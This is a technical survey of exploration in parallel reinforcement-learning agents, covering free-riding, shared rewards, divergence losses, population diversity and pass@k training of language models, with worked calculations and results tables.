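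Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested the model on 100 people in groups of two or three. The safe option paid 10 a second. The risky option had a 50% chance of being good, in which case it paid an average of 25 a second, with one success every 100 seconds on average. Games lasted 120 seconds on average. The formula then gives a cut-off of 23% for one player and 16% for two. (Hoelzemann and Klein print 10% for two players, which does not follow from the formula they quote.) Without a success, the probability that the risky option is good falls from 50% to 23% after 119 seconds of trying it, and to 16% after 163 seconds. Two cooperating players should therefore spend up to 163 seconds on the risky option between them, while two self-interested players stop after a combined 119, as one person would.

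In some groups, the risky option had the same quality for everyone, so players could learn from one another. In the control groups, each player's risky option had its own quality, so partners' results were useless. Before a first success, pairs who could learn from each other spent 59% of their time on the risky option, versus 82% for control pairs. In groups of three, the figures were 54% and 84%.

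Someone who also sees a partner fail has good reason to give up sooner, which explains part of this gap without free-riding. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore also compared people who were equally pessimistic, within the range of pessimism where the theory predicts free-riding. These people still tried the risky option significantly less when they could learn from a partner.

Players can overcome free-riding, at least in part, if they can react to what the others have done and not just to the current probability that the risky option is good (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019, *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*). They can then threaten to permanently stop trying the risky option if anyone shirks. This solves the problem completely when evidence builds up gradually. When a single success settles the question, as it does behind the good door, the threat only partly works, because after a success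 everybody wants to use the risky option and nobody would carry out the threat.

Learning algorithms can also benefit from letting others explore. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) measures an agent's regret, the reward it misses by not always choosing the best option. If an agent has to explore for itself, its regret normally keeps growing slowly, but if it can watch another agent explore by a standard rule, it can keep its regret below a fixed limit forever.

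The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) used ten copies of a small model as agents in repeated games and varied how many of the others' past actions each agent could see. In one game, a token paid into a common pool returned 0.5 to its owner and 5 to the group. The group's total payoff fell from 9,299 when the agents could not see individual contributions to 5,514 when they could see all of them, because they copied one another's low contributions.

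In another game, where the agents could discover a better option, more visibility raised the total from 1,823 to 2,031, close to the maximum of about 2,050. But that game doesn't test free-riding, because no agent had to make a sacrifice for the group. Even an agent that explored alone gave up 8 and got back 24, which left it with 16 instead of the safe 10. Ilami and Heydari also did not train the models on these payoffs, so their results show how existing models behave in such games, which may differ from how they would behave after training on each agent's own reward.

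### Results on three tasks

Parisotto and colleagues trained parallel agents with the maximum and with the standard deviation, and compared them with RL2 and E-RL2. Besides the ten doors, they used two tasks with three goals each, one worth +1 and two worth −1. In Color-Choice, the agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid, sees only a narrow strip ahead of it, and has 15 steps to reach a coloured goal. It can learn whether a colour is the good one only by entering that goal. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints must move its tip to one of three target positions. The table shows how often the exploit policy reached the good door or goal after training.

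| Method | Ten doors | Color-Choice | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL2 | 0% | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| E-RL2 | 59.5% | 22.0% | 29.4% |
| Parallel, maximum | 100% | 43.7% | 61.4% |
| Parallel, standard deviation | 99.7% | 43.9% | 58.9% |

RL2's poor results have more than one cause. In the ten-door task, doing nothing is the best policy for its objective. In the tasks with three goals, an agent that searched well and then kept returning to the good goal would average +2 over the three explore episodes and the exploit episode, so RL2's objective favours searching. Early in training, however, its agents stopped entering goals. They later started again in Reacher, but not in Color-Choice.

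The parallel agents were far from solving the harder tasks. In Color-Choice, they entered an average of 2.1 of the three goals while exploring. Entering two is enough to identify the good goal, but the exploit policy reached it in only 44% of series. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore probably in using this information to find the right colour again in 15 steps with a narrow field of view.

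It is also hard to say how much the reward-sharing scheme contributed, because the parallel agents differed from E-RL2 in other ways. Notably, they trained with a divergence loss that pushed them towards different actions. With that loss, even the zero scheme reached 92% on the ten doors, so the maximum probably accounts for only a small part of the rise from 59.5% to 100%. Each figure is an average over just three training runs.

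### Why one agent did nothing

In the ten-door task, nine of the parallel agents learned to each open a different door while the tenth did nothing. This doesn't hurt the exploit policy, because if all nine doors are bad, the last one must be good. Parisotto and colleagues explain that the idle agent allowed the group to learn at low risk, and that the agents rarely tried anything else after settling on this arrangement.

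The arithmetic of the maximum supports this explanation. Suppose that all ten agents open doors at random early in training. About 35% of the time they all miss the good door and the maximum is −1, which pulls its average down to −0.28. If one agent does nothing instead, the maximum cannot fall below 0, and its average rises to +0.06. Training therefore favours having one agent that does nothing.

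Later, the other nine agents have learned to open nine different doors. They find the prize in 90% of series, and the maximum averages 0.09. The idle agent could raise this to 0.10, but only by opening the one remaining door. While it was still trying doors at random, the average would drop to almost zero, because in the series where the other nine all fail, it would usually fail too, and the group would no longer have its safe return of 0.

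Training on the standard deviation also favours an idle agent because its reward of 0 differs from the −1 that most of the others get. If ten agents open ten different doors, nine of them get −1 and the standard deviation is 0.33. With one agent idle, it averages 0.41. It would rise to about 0.50 if only five or six agents opened doors and the rest did nothing, because the rewards would be split almost evenly between −1 and 0. Such a group would miss the good door in four or five series out of ten. The divergence loss probably kept the agents from ending up there, since without it, those trained on the standard deviation opened only 4.64 different doors on average.

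### What the experiments left out

Parisotto and colleagues never trained parallel agents on their own rewards or on summed rewards. They argue against these two schemes from the definitions and from RL2's failure with a single agent. The argument is convincing for the ten doors, because a search loses 8.01 and one prize of 0.1 cannot make up for that. It is much weaker for Color-Choice and Reacher, where two agents that enter different goals lose 0.67 between them on average, and the exploit episode can then bring in +1. Summed rewards therefore favour searching in both tasks, and agents trained on them might have learned to explore without ignoring any losses.

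The experiments also did not measure harm. A bad door, goal or target position only took 1 off the return. Parisotto and colleagues scored the methods by success in the exploit episode and by the number of different goals entered, and they counted more goals as better exploration even when the goals were bad. On a real robot arm, touching the wrong target could break something, so a method that reached more targets could also do more damage.

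## Divergence losses that keep parallel agents different

Parisotto and colleagues combined shared rewards with a *divergence loss*, the training term that pushes agents towards different actions. In the ten-door task, success fell much further when they removed this term than when they removed the shared reward.

### Why parallel agents become alike

If ten agents each open one of ten doors at random, they open about 6.5 different doors on average and find the prize 65% of the time. That falls to 10% if they have all settled on the same door. The nine extra openings then reveal nothing new, but each still brings −1 if the door is bad.

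Ordinary training tends to produce such duplicates. Peng, Sun and Zhou (2020), in *Non-local Policy Optimization via Diversity-regularized Collaborative Exploration*, trained groups of five agents on simulated walking tasks. Each agent had its own network, but all five learned from their pooled experience. Because a policy depends heavily on its training data, Peng and colleagues expect agents with the same data to become identical over time. The group then achieves no more than one agent with a larger batch.

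Sharing the reward does not separate the agents either. Suppose three agents start with the same policy, which opens each of three doors with equal probability, and all receive the maximum of their returns. The maximum is highest on average when they open three different doors. But while the other two agents choose at random, every door is equally good for the third, so its expected update favours no door, and the agents can only become different by chance.

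During training, a single policy also often collapses onto a few solutions, even when others earn nearly the same reward, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Two measures of difference

To push policies apart, a designer needs a number for how far apart they are. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the probabilities that two policies, P and Q, give to the same actions:

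KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ), summed over the actions a

Suppose agent A opens the left door with probability 0.9 and the right door with probability 0.1, while agent B opens each with probability 0.5. Then

KL(A‖B) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

In the other direction, KL(B‖A) is about 0.51. Parisotto and colleagues add the two directions to get a symmetric version, here 0.88.

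The *Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence* compares each policy with the average of the two, M, which in this example gives the left door 0.7 and the right door 0.3:

JS(A, B) = ½ KL(A‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M) ≈ ½ · 0.116 + ½ · 0.087 ≈ 0.10

| Agent A (left, right) | Agent B (left, right) | Symmetric KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 9.01 | 0.64 |
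| 0.9999, 0.0001 | 0.0001, 0.9999 | 18.42 | 0.69 |

In the last two rows, the agents already do opposite things almost every time. The symmetric KL divergence still doubles from one row to the next, and it has no upper limit. The JS divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so with JS, agents this different gain almost nothing by becoming more extreme.

Both divergences change very little when the agents are nearly identical. If B opens the left door with probability 0.5 and A does so with probability 0.51, KL(A‖B) is only 0.0002. If A's probability is 0.6, it is 0.02, a hundred times as much for ten times the difference. Between identical agents the gradient is zero, so something else, such as different random starting weights, has to create the first differences, which the divergence loss then enlarges.

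### The pairwise loss, step by step

Comparing what two agents actually did would be misleading, because agents with identical policies act differently when they are in different places. Parisotto and colleagues therefore compare what two agents would do after the same history:

1. Every agent plays its explore episodes, and the program stores its action probabilities at each step.
2. The program shuffles the recorded histories so that each agent gets one from another agent.
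3. Each agent's network reads the borrowed history from the beginning. This gives it the memory it would have had in the other agent's place, and it outputs its own action probabilities at each step.
4. The program computes the divergence between these probabilities and the stored ones, and adds up the results over all steps.
5. It multiplies the sum by a coefficient and includes it in the training objective, so that updates increase the divergence as well as the reward.

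Comparing all 45 pairs of ten agents at every update would be slow, so each shuffle samples ten pairings.

Parisotto and colleagues chose the divergence and its coefficient separately for each task after a limited search. They used JS with a coefficient of 0.05 for the doors, symmetric KL with 0.0001 for Color-Choice, and JS with 0.001 for Reacher. The coefficients are not directly comparable, because symmetric KL can take much larger values and the divergence is summed over up to 15 steps in the two harder tasks.

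In the door task, the JS loss almost specifies the solution. The loss is highest when no two of the ten agents ever choose the same action, which leaves one of the eleven actions unused. The group then opens at least nine doors, which is enough to locate the prize, so a group that maximised this loss would search perfectly even without any reward.

### Removing the loss

Parisotto and colleagues tested the components separately on the ten doors, with three training runs per row.

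| Reward while exploring | Divergence loss | Success | Different doors opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | yes | 100% | 9.00 |
| standard deviation | yes | 99.7% | 9.00 |
| maximum plus standard deviation | yes | 99.0% | 9.00 |
| zero | yes | 92.0% (± 11) | 8.67 |
| maximum | no | 4.67% (± 6.6) | 9.00 |
| standard deviation | no | 0% | 4.64 |
| zero | no | 0% | 6.15 |

With the divergence loss, agents that received no exploratory reward still did well, and at first they learned faster than those trained on the maximum, passing 50% after 1,750 updates instead of 2,750. But their results varied much more. The averages are consistent with two runs that reached nine doors and 100% success and one that stuck at eight doors and 76%. The shared reward seems mainly to have made success more reliable.

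Without the divergence loss, the maximum still led the agents to open nine doors, which gave the exploit policy enough information to find the prize every time. Yet it succeeded in fewer than 5% of series, while opening a door at random would have succeeded in 10%. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the exploit policy collapsed "too early", before the explore policies had learned to enter goals.

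The rewards make this explanation plausible. The exploit policy loses 1 for opening a wrong door and gains 0.1 for opening the right one, so opening a door is better than doing nothing only if it is right more than 91% of the time. Early in training, the policy cannot yet use the explorers' reports, and opening a random door loses 0.89 on average, so it learns to do nothing. Once it almost never opens a door, it gets no practice in using the reports, however good they become. With the divergence loss, the agents were opening nine doors in under 1,000 updates, probably soon enough to prevent this.

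Parisotto and colleagues think that better tuning of the entropy term, which keeps a policy's choices spread out, could stop the early collapse. If so, agents trained on the maximum might not need the divergence loss. The other two schemes would still need it to search well, since agents with zero exploratory reward opened no more doors than expected by chance.

The last row also shows that running agents in parallel was not enough. E-RL2's single agent opened a similar number of doors and succeeded in 59.5% of series, while its parallel version without the divergence loss never succeeded. The divergence loss therefore accounts for most of the parallel method's success in this task. But the task suits the loss unusually well, because acting differently from the other agents is almost the same as searching well. Parisotto and colleagues did not repeat the test on Color-Choice or Reacher, where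 two agents can act differently at every step and still reach the same goal.

### When difference gets in the way

Peng and colleagues found nearly the opposite with walking robots. Each agent received a bonus for the squared distance between its average action and those of the other agents. They compared a group of five agents with a single agent trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and the group collected as much data in total as the single agent. With a four-legged robot, the best agent in the group scored 2,518 and the single agent scored 1,231. The group method did better on four of the five tasks.

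Most of this gain came from pooling the data, which brought a considerable improvement even without the diversity bonus. When the bonus was used without pooled data, learning broke down. The agents moved apart, which increased the bonus and drove them further apart until the values became infinite. This could happen because the bonus used squared distance, which has no upper limit. A JS loss would have levelled off.

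The two tasks probably differ because of what the group has to accomplish. A walking robot earns reward throughout an episode and needs only one good gait, so five random starting points may supply enough variety. The door-openers have to cover every alternative but one. Group size mattered for the robots too, with performance peaking at seven agents and falling by ten. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to agents that learned distinctive but weak behaviour and lowered the others' performance through the shared data.

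*Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* explains how difference can waste data. In its set-up, a leader policy learns from the rollouts of several follower policies. The leader has to weight each follower action by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for it. Suppose a follower goes left with probability 0.9 and the leader with probability 0.5. Among 100 follower actions, about 90 go left and get a weight of 0.56, while 10 go right and get a weight of 5. Ten actions then carry half the total weight, and the standard formula for effective sample size,

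(Σw)² / Σw²

gives 36. The leader learns about as much as from 36 actions of its own. If the follower goes left with probability 0.99, the figure drops to 4.

The paper's method, Coupled Policy Optimization, keeps each follower's KL divergence from the leader small. This is the opposite of a divergence loss. It is closer to a reference penalty, except that the leader keeps changing. To keep the followers from becoming too similar, the method also trains a classifier to predict which policy took an action, and rewards the followers for being easy to tell apart. Coupled Policy Optimization learned faster and performed better than a version of the leader-follower method without these controls, including on tasks with a simulated robot hand.

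### Measuring the whole group

A loss that adds up distances between pairs can be high even if most of the agents are copies. *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (2024) describes how one policy can move far enough from the others to raise the total while the rest concentrate on the task. It instead uses the smallest distance between any two policies, which is zero if any pair is identical. The JS divergence also limits the problem, because an outlier can add at most ln 2 per pair.

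Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure the diversity of the group as a whole. They describe each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of states, and compute a similarity for every pair, from 1 for identical policies down towards 0 for very different ones. Their measure is the determinant of the matrix of these similarities, which corresponds to the volume that the policies span. For two agents with similarity k, it is 1 − k².

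Suppose every pair of agents in a group of three has a similarity of 0.5, while a second group has two identical agents and a third with a similarity of 0 to both. If the difference between two agents is 1 minus their similarity, the average difference is 0.5 in the first group and 0.67 in the second, so the group with the duplicate scores higher. The volume is 0.5 for the first group and 0 for the second, because any exact duplicate makes the volume zero, however different the other agents are.

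Parker-Holder and colleagues train the group on the sum of the agents' rewards plus this volume times a weight. During training, the algorithm switches the weight between 0 and 0.5, depending on which value has recently led to improvement. In one test, the reward increased as the agent got closer to its goal, but a wall stood in between, and going around it meant first moving away from the goal. With five agents, the method got past the wall in all ten runs. The same optimizer without a diversity term stayed stuck at the wall, as did an earlier method that rewards the average distance between agents.

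They also trained a simulated humanoid to run. It collects about 5,000 points just by standing upright for a whole episode, so many agents never learn to move forward. Over seven runs, the median score of the best agent was 6,091 with the volume term, 5,654 for five agents without it, and 5,727 for a single agent. As with the doors, running several agents without the volume term was no better than running one.

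Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, tie difference to performance. Their method, RePPO, starts from an objective that adds up the quality of all policies and subtracts a penalty for every pair that behaves alike:

S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) · exp( −‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ² )

where fᵢ is the quality of policy i, bᵢ describes its behaviour in numbers that the designer has chosen, and ℓ sets how far the penalty reaches. Two policies of quality 4 with identical behaviour score 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, the same as one policy alone, so a duplicate adds nothing. The penalty is small if either policy is bad, which means that a weak policy gains little by being unusual.

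The formula can reward a policy for getting worse. If a policy of quality 0.25 behaves exactly like one of quality 4, the score is 3.25. If the weaker policy's quality falls to 0.01, the score rises to 3.81. Hedayatian and colleagues found that this incentive made training extremely unstable, so RePPO always gives task reward its full weight and uses the formula only to make the policies behave differently. On Atari games, RePPO's policies performed about as well as ordinary PPO and were much more varied. Hedayatian and colleagues also applied RePPO to language models, for which other researchers have developed rewards for varied answers.

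### Counting the places a group visits

Policies can choose different actions and still visit the same states. De Paola and colleagues avoid this problem by using the entropy of the states the agents visit.

Two agents in a corridor between two rooms could specialise, with one always going left and the other always right, or both could toss a coin. Over many trials, either pair visits the two rooms equally often, so the entropy of the rooms visited is ln 2 in both cases. But the specialists cover both rooms in every trial, while the coin-tossers end up in the same room in half of them. De Paola and colleagues therefore maximise the average entropy of the states visited in one batch of rollouts, instead of the entropy over infinitely many trials. All agents receive the group's entropy as their reward, and each updates its own policy.

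The experiments tested groups of two, four and six agents in two small grids with 43 states, one with two rooms joined by a corridor and one with a maze. Each rollout lasted only 8 or 10 steps. The baseline was a single policy given as many rollouts as the group had agents. Over five runs, the groups reached higher entropy and visited more states than the single policy, although each additional agent helped less.

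De Paola and colleagues then used the data to train new agents offline, without further trials. They set each state as the goal in turn and checked whether an agent could learn to reach it from the recorded rollouts. Agents learned to reach far more goals with data from the specialised groups than with data from the single policy or from random actions.

*K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 1,000 simulated four-legged robots called ants. One network produced 10 or 50 policies, which shared most of their weights but had separate output layers. The entropy estimate used the distance from each visited state to its near neighbours, including states visited by other policies, so a policy raised the estimate by going where the others had not been.

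On open ground, the single policy had the highest entropy. Ten policies came close, and fifty learned more slowly because each had only 20 of the 1,000 robots. On stairs and in caves, the fifty policies did better. Policies can differ greatly from one another while each explores poorly. On open ground, the average KL divergence between the states one of the fifty policies visited and those the others visited was 1.33, the highest value in any terrain, yet the group covered less there than the single policy did.

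To train the ants to reach a goal, the researchers started from whichever of the fifty policies already reached it most often. Early learning was faster than when they started from the single exploratory policy, but the final success rates were similar. Both starting points led to much better results than random weights.

### When one shared policy is enough

In *One Policy is Enough*, Cisneros-Velarde, Lyu and colleagues (2022) proved that parallel agents do not always need to differ. They studied *reward-free exploration*, in which agents first collect data without any reward, and a central program later uses the data to find a good policy for whatever reward it is given. In every round, all P agents follow the same policy. After the round, the program recomputes the policy from all the data so far, adding a bonus for actions whose results are still uncertain. The policy therefore varies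 between rounds rather than between agents.

After K rounds, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most

A / √(KP) + B / K

where A and B depend on the size of the task and on logarithmic factors. The first term depends only on the total number of rollouts, KP, so for this term ten agents over 100 rounds are as good as one agent over 1,000. The second term is the price of running agents in parallel, and it shrinks only with more rounds. Leaving A and B aside, 100 agents and 100 rounds make both terms 0.01, while 100 agents and 10,000 rounds make them 0.001 and 0.0001.

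Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of rollouts that any method needs, even if every agent has its own policy. Their method matches this limit in its dependence on K and P when the number of agents is at most on the order of the number of rounds. In that case, giving agents different policies could improve only the factors that depend on the task. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues consider this condition on the number of agents realistic, citing the game-playing system AlphaZero, which trained on 700,000 batches with 5,000 processors.

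In *Deployment Efficient Reward-Free Exploration with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues also need few distinct policies. Their algorithm explores the same kind of environment near-optimally with at most H of them, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

The number of rounds explains much of the conflict with the door results. In each new door task, the agents all act once, at the same moment, and the search ends. With K = 1, the second term does not shrink, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. If the ten agents had five rounds in which to open doors at random, they would find the prize 99.5% of the time, compared with 65% in one round, and assigning each agent a different door would barely improve their chances. De Paola and colleagues likewise evaluate each group on a single short batch in their grid experiments.

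The theorem also assumes a *linear* environment. A known list of d features must describe every situation and action, and the rewards and the probability of each next situation must be linear functions of those features. The program can then calculate its uncertainty about any action. A neural network that learns from pixels or joint angles has no such list and no reliable measure of its own uncertainty, so it may stop exploring before it has covered the task. Finally, the theorem assumes that exploratory trials carry no penalty, so the agents have no reason to stay idle.

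### A dangerous act counts as variety

Divergence losses, volume and state entropy do not distinguish useful differences from harmful ones. Suppose four agents have four actions, three safe and one that breaks the machine, and three of the agents have settled on different safe actions. If the fourth copies one of them, five of the six pairs differ, and the JS divergences add up to 5 ln 2, or 3.47. If it breaks the machine, all six pairs differ and the sum is 4.16. The loss therefore favours the dangerous action because no other agent takes it. Adding agents makes this worse once every safe action is taken.

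With the coefficient of 0.05 from the door task, the fourth agent gains about 0.035 by breaking the machine. If each agent received its own reward, a penalty of −1 would easily outweigh that. Under the maximum scheme, the penalty doesn't count as long as another agent does better, so the fourth agent still has an incentive to break the machine.

State entropy has the same defect. A robot that falls down a stairwell reaches a state the others have not visited, which increases the group's entropy. The uncertainty bonus of Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues also draws agents towards whatever they have not tried. RePPO gives the designer more control over which differences in behaviour count. The designer could ask for variety in gait but not in force of impact, though this guards only against dangers the designer has thought of. RePPO also takes quality into account, but that helps only if the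 damage lowers the reward.

Making all agents alike is not safer, however. Suppose one of ten doors is trapped and destroys every robot that opens it, and nobody knows which door it is. Ten robots that open ten different doors always lose exactly one robot. Ten robots with the same policy all open the same door, so they usually lose none, but one time in ten they are all destroyed. The expected loss is one robot in both cases, but only the identical robots can all be lost in a single round.

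## Training language models on the best of several answers

Developers usually reward each of a language model's parallel answers for its own score. Since 2025, some have instead based the reward on the best answer in a group. Parisotto and colleagues tried this maximum scheme in 2019 in a task with closed doors.

### How GRPO scores a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, the usual way of rewarding single answers. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group instead of training a second network to predict the reward. Such a network is typically about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to train when the reward arrives only after the last token. GRPO divides the difference between the answer's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the resulting advantage to every token in the answer.

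A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for diverging from a reference model keep the model from changing too fast. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO, with groups of 64 answers, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

In the earlier example of one correct answer in four, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 turns the advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 into +1.73 and −0.58. A single correct answer among 64 would get +7.9. The division therefore gives large advantages whenever nearly all the answers agree, whether the question is very hard or very easy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this a bias but notes that removing the division would weaken the signal from questions with only a few correct answers.

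### Why rewarding single answers narrows a model

Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method 30% of the time and by an unusual method 3% of the time. Both methods are correct, so they receive the same advantage, but the familiar one gets ten times as much reinforcement because it appears ten times as often. The unusual method appears in only about 11% of groups of four answers. Training may make it very rare, even if it is the only method that works on some harder problem.

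Unfamiliar methods also fail more often at first. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, note that a solution with the right idea but a wrong final answer earns nothing, while a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer earns full reward. They argue that this pushes models towards safe choices. After ordinary training on mazes drawn in text characters, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 13.9% of test mazes with one attempt per maze and only 14.4% with several.

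Other training runs have narrowed models less severely. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests a related form of training on the small model Gemma 3 4B. On one reasoning benchmark, single-answer accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but could solve hardly any new ones. Training can also reduce the number of problems a model can solve, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes comparing the trained model with the original at 256 attempts per problem, alongside the usual single-answer score.

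### Pass@k and its gradient

The probability that at least one of k answers is correct is *pass@k*. If a model answers a given prompt correctly with probability p, and the answers are independent, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@1 is just p. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its prompts.

Training needs to know how much pass@k changes when p changes. Differentiating gives

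d(pass@k)/dp = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

By the chain rule, the gradient of pass@k for a prompt is this weight times the gradient of pass@1 for the same prompt. Here are the values for k = 8:

| p | pass@8 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.0000008 |

With eight attempts, the model almost always solves a prompt that it solves half the time with one, so there is little to gain from improving it. The weight is above 1 only when p is below about 26%. It is largest for prompts the model never solves, but those provide no training signal. If p is 0.001, even 32 answers include a correct one only about 3% of the time.

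A high pass@k can also come from guessing. A model that guesses correctly 1% of the time scores 28% at k = 32 and 92% at k = 256. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 for this reason.

### From random groups to an exact advantage

Chen and colleagues developed three versions of Pass@k Training. The first, full sampling, splits the answers to a prompt into separate groups of k. Each group's reward is the highest reward among its members, and every member receives the group's advantage.

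With four answers, one of them correct, and k = 2, the program pairs the answers at random. The pair with the correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the other pair gets 0, which makes the advantages +1 and −1. The wrong answer paired with the correct one therefore gets +1, and training reinforces it as strongly as the correct answer. The other two wrong answers get −1, although they may be no worse than the wrong answer that got +1.

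The second version, bootstrap sampling, reuses answers by drawing overlapping groups at random. From 32 answers it draws 32 groups, then adds up each answer's advantages across the groups that contain it. In one comparison, this worked about as well as full sampling with 128 answers and used roughly a quarter of the computation. An answer's total still depends partly on luck, because one wrong answer may share more groups with a correct one than another wrong answer does.

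The third version, the analytical advantage, averages over every possible group. With N answers, of which W are wrong, the average group reward is

R = 1 − C(W, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The standard deviation is σ = √(R(1 − R)), and the advantages are

A(correct) = (1 − R) / σ

A(wrong) = (1 − R − C(W − 1, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1)) / σ

In the example, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct answer, so R and σ are both 0.5. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1. For a wrong answer, C(2, 1)/C(3, 1) is 2/3, so the advantage is (0.5 − 0.67)/0.5 = −0.33. Random pairing gives the same result on average, because a wrong answer gets +1 one time in three and −1 otherwise.

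The formula for wrong answers simplifies to

A(wrong) = −(1 − W/N) · C(W − 1, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1) / σ

which is never positive. Averaging therefore removes the accidental rewards for bad answers.

| Correct answers out of 4 | Ordinary advantage (correct, wrong) | Pass@2 advantage (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73, −0.58 | +1.00, −0.33 |
| 2 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.45, −0.45 |
| 3 | +0.58, −1.73 | 0, 0 |

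The correct answer's advantage shrinks by the same factor as the drop from −0.58 to −0.33, so the drop does not by itself show greater tolerance for wrong answers, which is how Chen and colleagues motivate the method. When answers are either right or wrong and the advantages add up to zero, the ratio between the two advantages depends only on how many answers are right. For any one prompt, pass@k training therefore updates the model in the same direction as ordinary training, but by a different amount. This changes how much each prompt counts. With three correct answers out of four, for example, every pair contains a correct one, and the prompt drops out of training.

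The incentive for variety comes from the mix of prompts. Suppose a model knows two methods, each of which works on half the problems, and cannot tell beforehand which one a problem needs. If it always uses the same method, pass@1 and pass@2 are both 50%. If it picks a method at random each time, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@2 rises to 75%. Ordinary training rewards both policies equally, while pass@2 training rewards the random one more.

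### Results of Pass@k Training

The three versions performed very differently on the mazes. All used the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training set had 40,000 mazes, from 9 by 9 to 15 by 15 characters, and the test set also included smaller and larger ones.

| Training on mazes | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Pass@k, full sampling | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Pass@k, bootstrap sampling | 16.8% | 26.7% |
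| Pass@k, analytical advantage | 47.7% | 65.0% |

Most of the gain came with the analytical advantage, so noise from random grouping seems to have been a serious problem. Full sampling even reduced single-answer accuracy slightly.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the occasional rewards for wrong answers were helping. They gave 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers a positive reward in otherwise ordinary training. The more wrong answers they rewarded, the further performance fell. Wrong answers became more varied under Pass@k Training, whereas their variety hardly changed under ordinary training.

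Chen and colleagues also tried other models and tasks, and added a second stage of ordinary training after Pass@k Training. Each cell below gives pass@1 and then pass@k, as percentages estimated from eight answers per question. The puzzles come from Enigmata, a collection of 36 types of logic puzzle, and the image problems come from two benchmarks of questions with pictures.

| Model and task | Untrained | Ordinary | Pass@k | Pass@k, then ordinary |
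|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 4.7, 10.1 | 12.9, 21.3 | 17.9, 29.8 | 30.8, 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | 10.9, 21.6 | 45.2, 56.0 | 44.5, 57.4 | 46.8, 57.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 1.1, 10.8 | 5.1, 10.9 | 5.0, 15.4 | 5.5, 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 24.6, 54.9 | 28.8, 57.6 | 29.0, 60.9 | 31.4, 58.6 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, image problems | 62.9, 76.4 | 63.7, 78.9 | 63.0, 80.0 | 64.4, 80.7 |

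Pass@k Training raised pass@k in every row compared with ordinary training. Its effect on pass@1 was large only for the 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles, and elsewhere pass@1 changed by less than one percentage point in either direction. The second stage raised every model's pass@1, although some of that gain may come from the additional training. The largest gain was for the smaller Qwen model on cryptographic puzzles, from 14.0% to 96.9%. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary training alone.

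Chen and colleagues conclude that exploration and exploitation do not conflict and can improve each other. They think easy problems draw ordinary training into a local optimum, and that this explains the benefit of Pass@k Training. Ordinary training puts the most total weight on problems that the model solves half the time, and Pass@k Training shifts that peak towards harder ones. They put the new peak at 25% accuracy for k = 8, but with 32 answers their formula gives 25% for k = 4 and 12.5% for k = 8. When they set the advantages of easy problems to zero in ordinary training, learning still stalled, but later.

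### When pass@k training lowers single-answer accuracy

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already specialised in mathematics, on pass@8 for 500 steps. They repeated this five times, with 2,000 training problems each time, and tested the model on 500 other problems, with 32 answers per problem.

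| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
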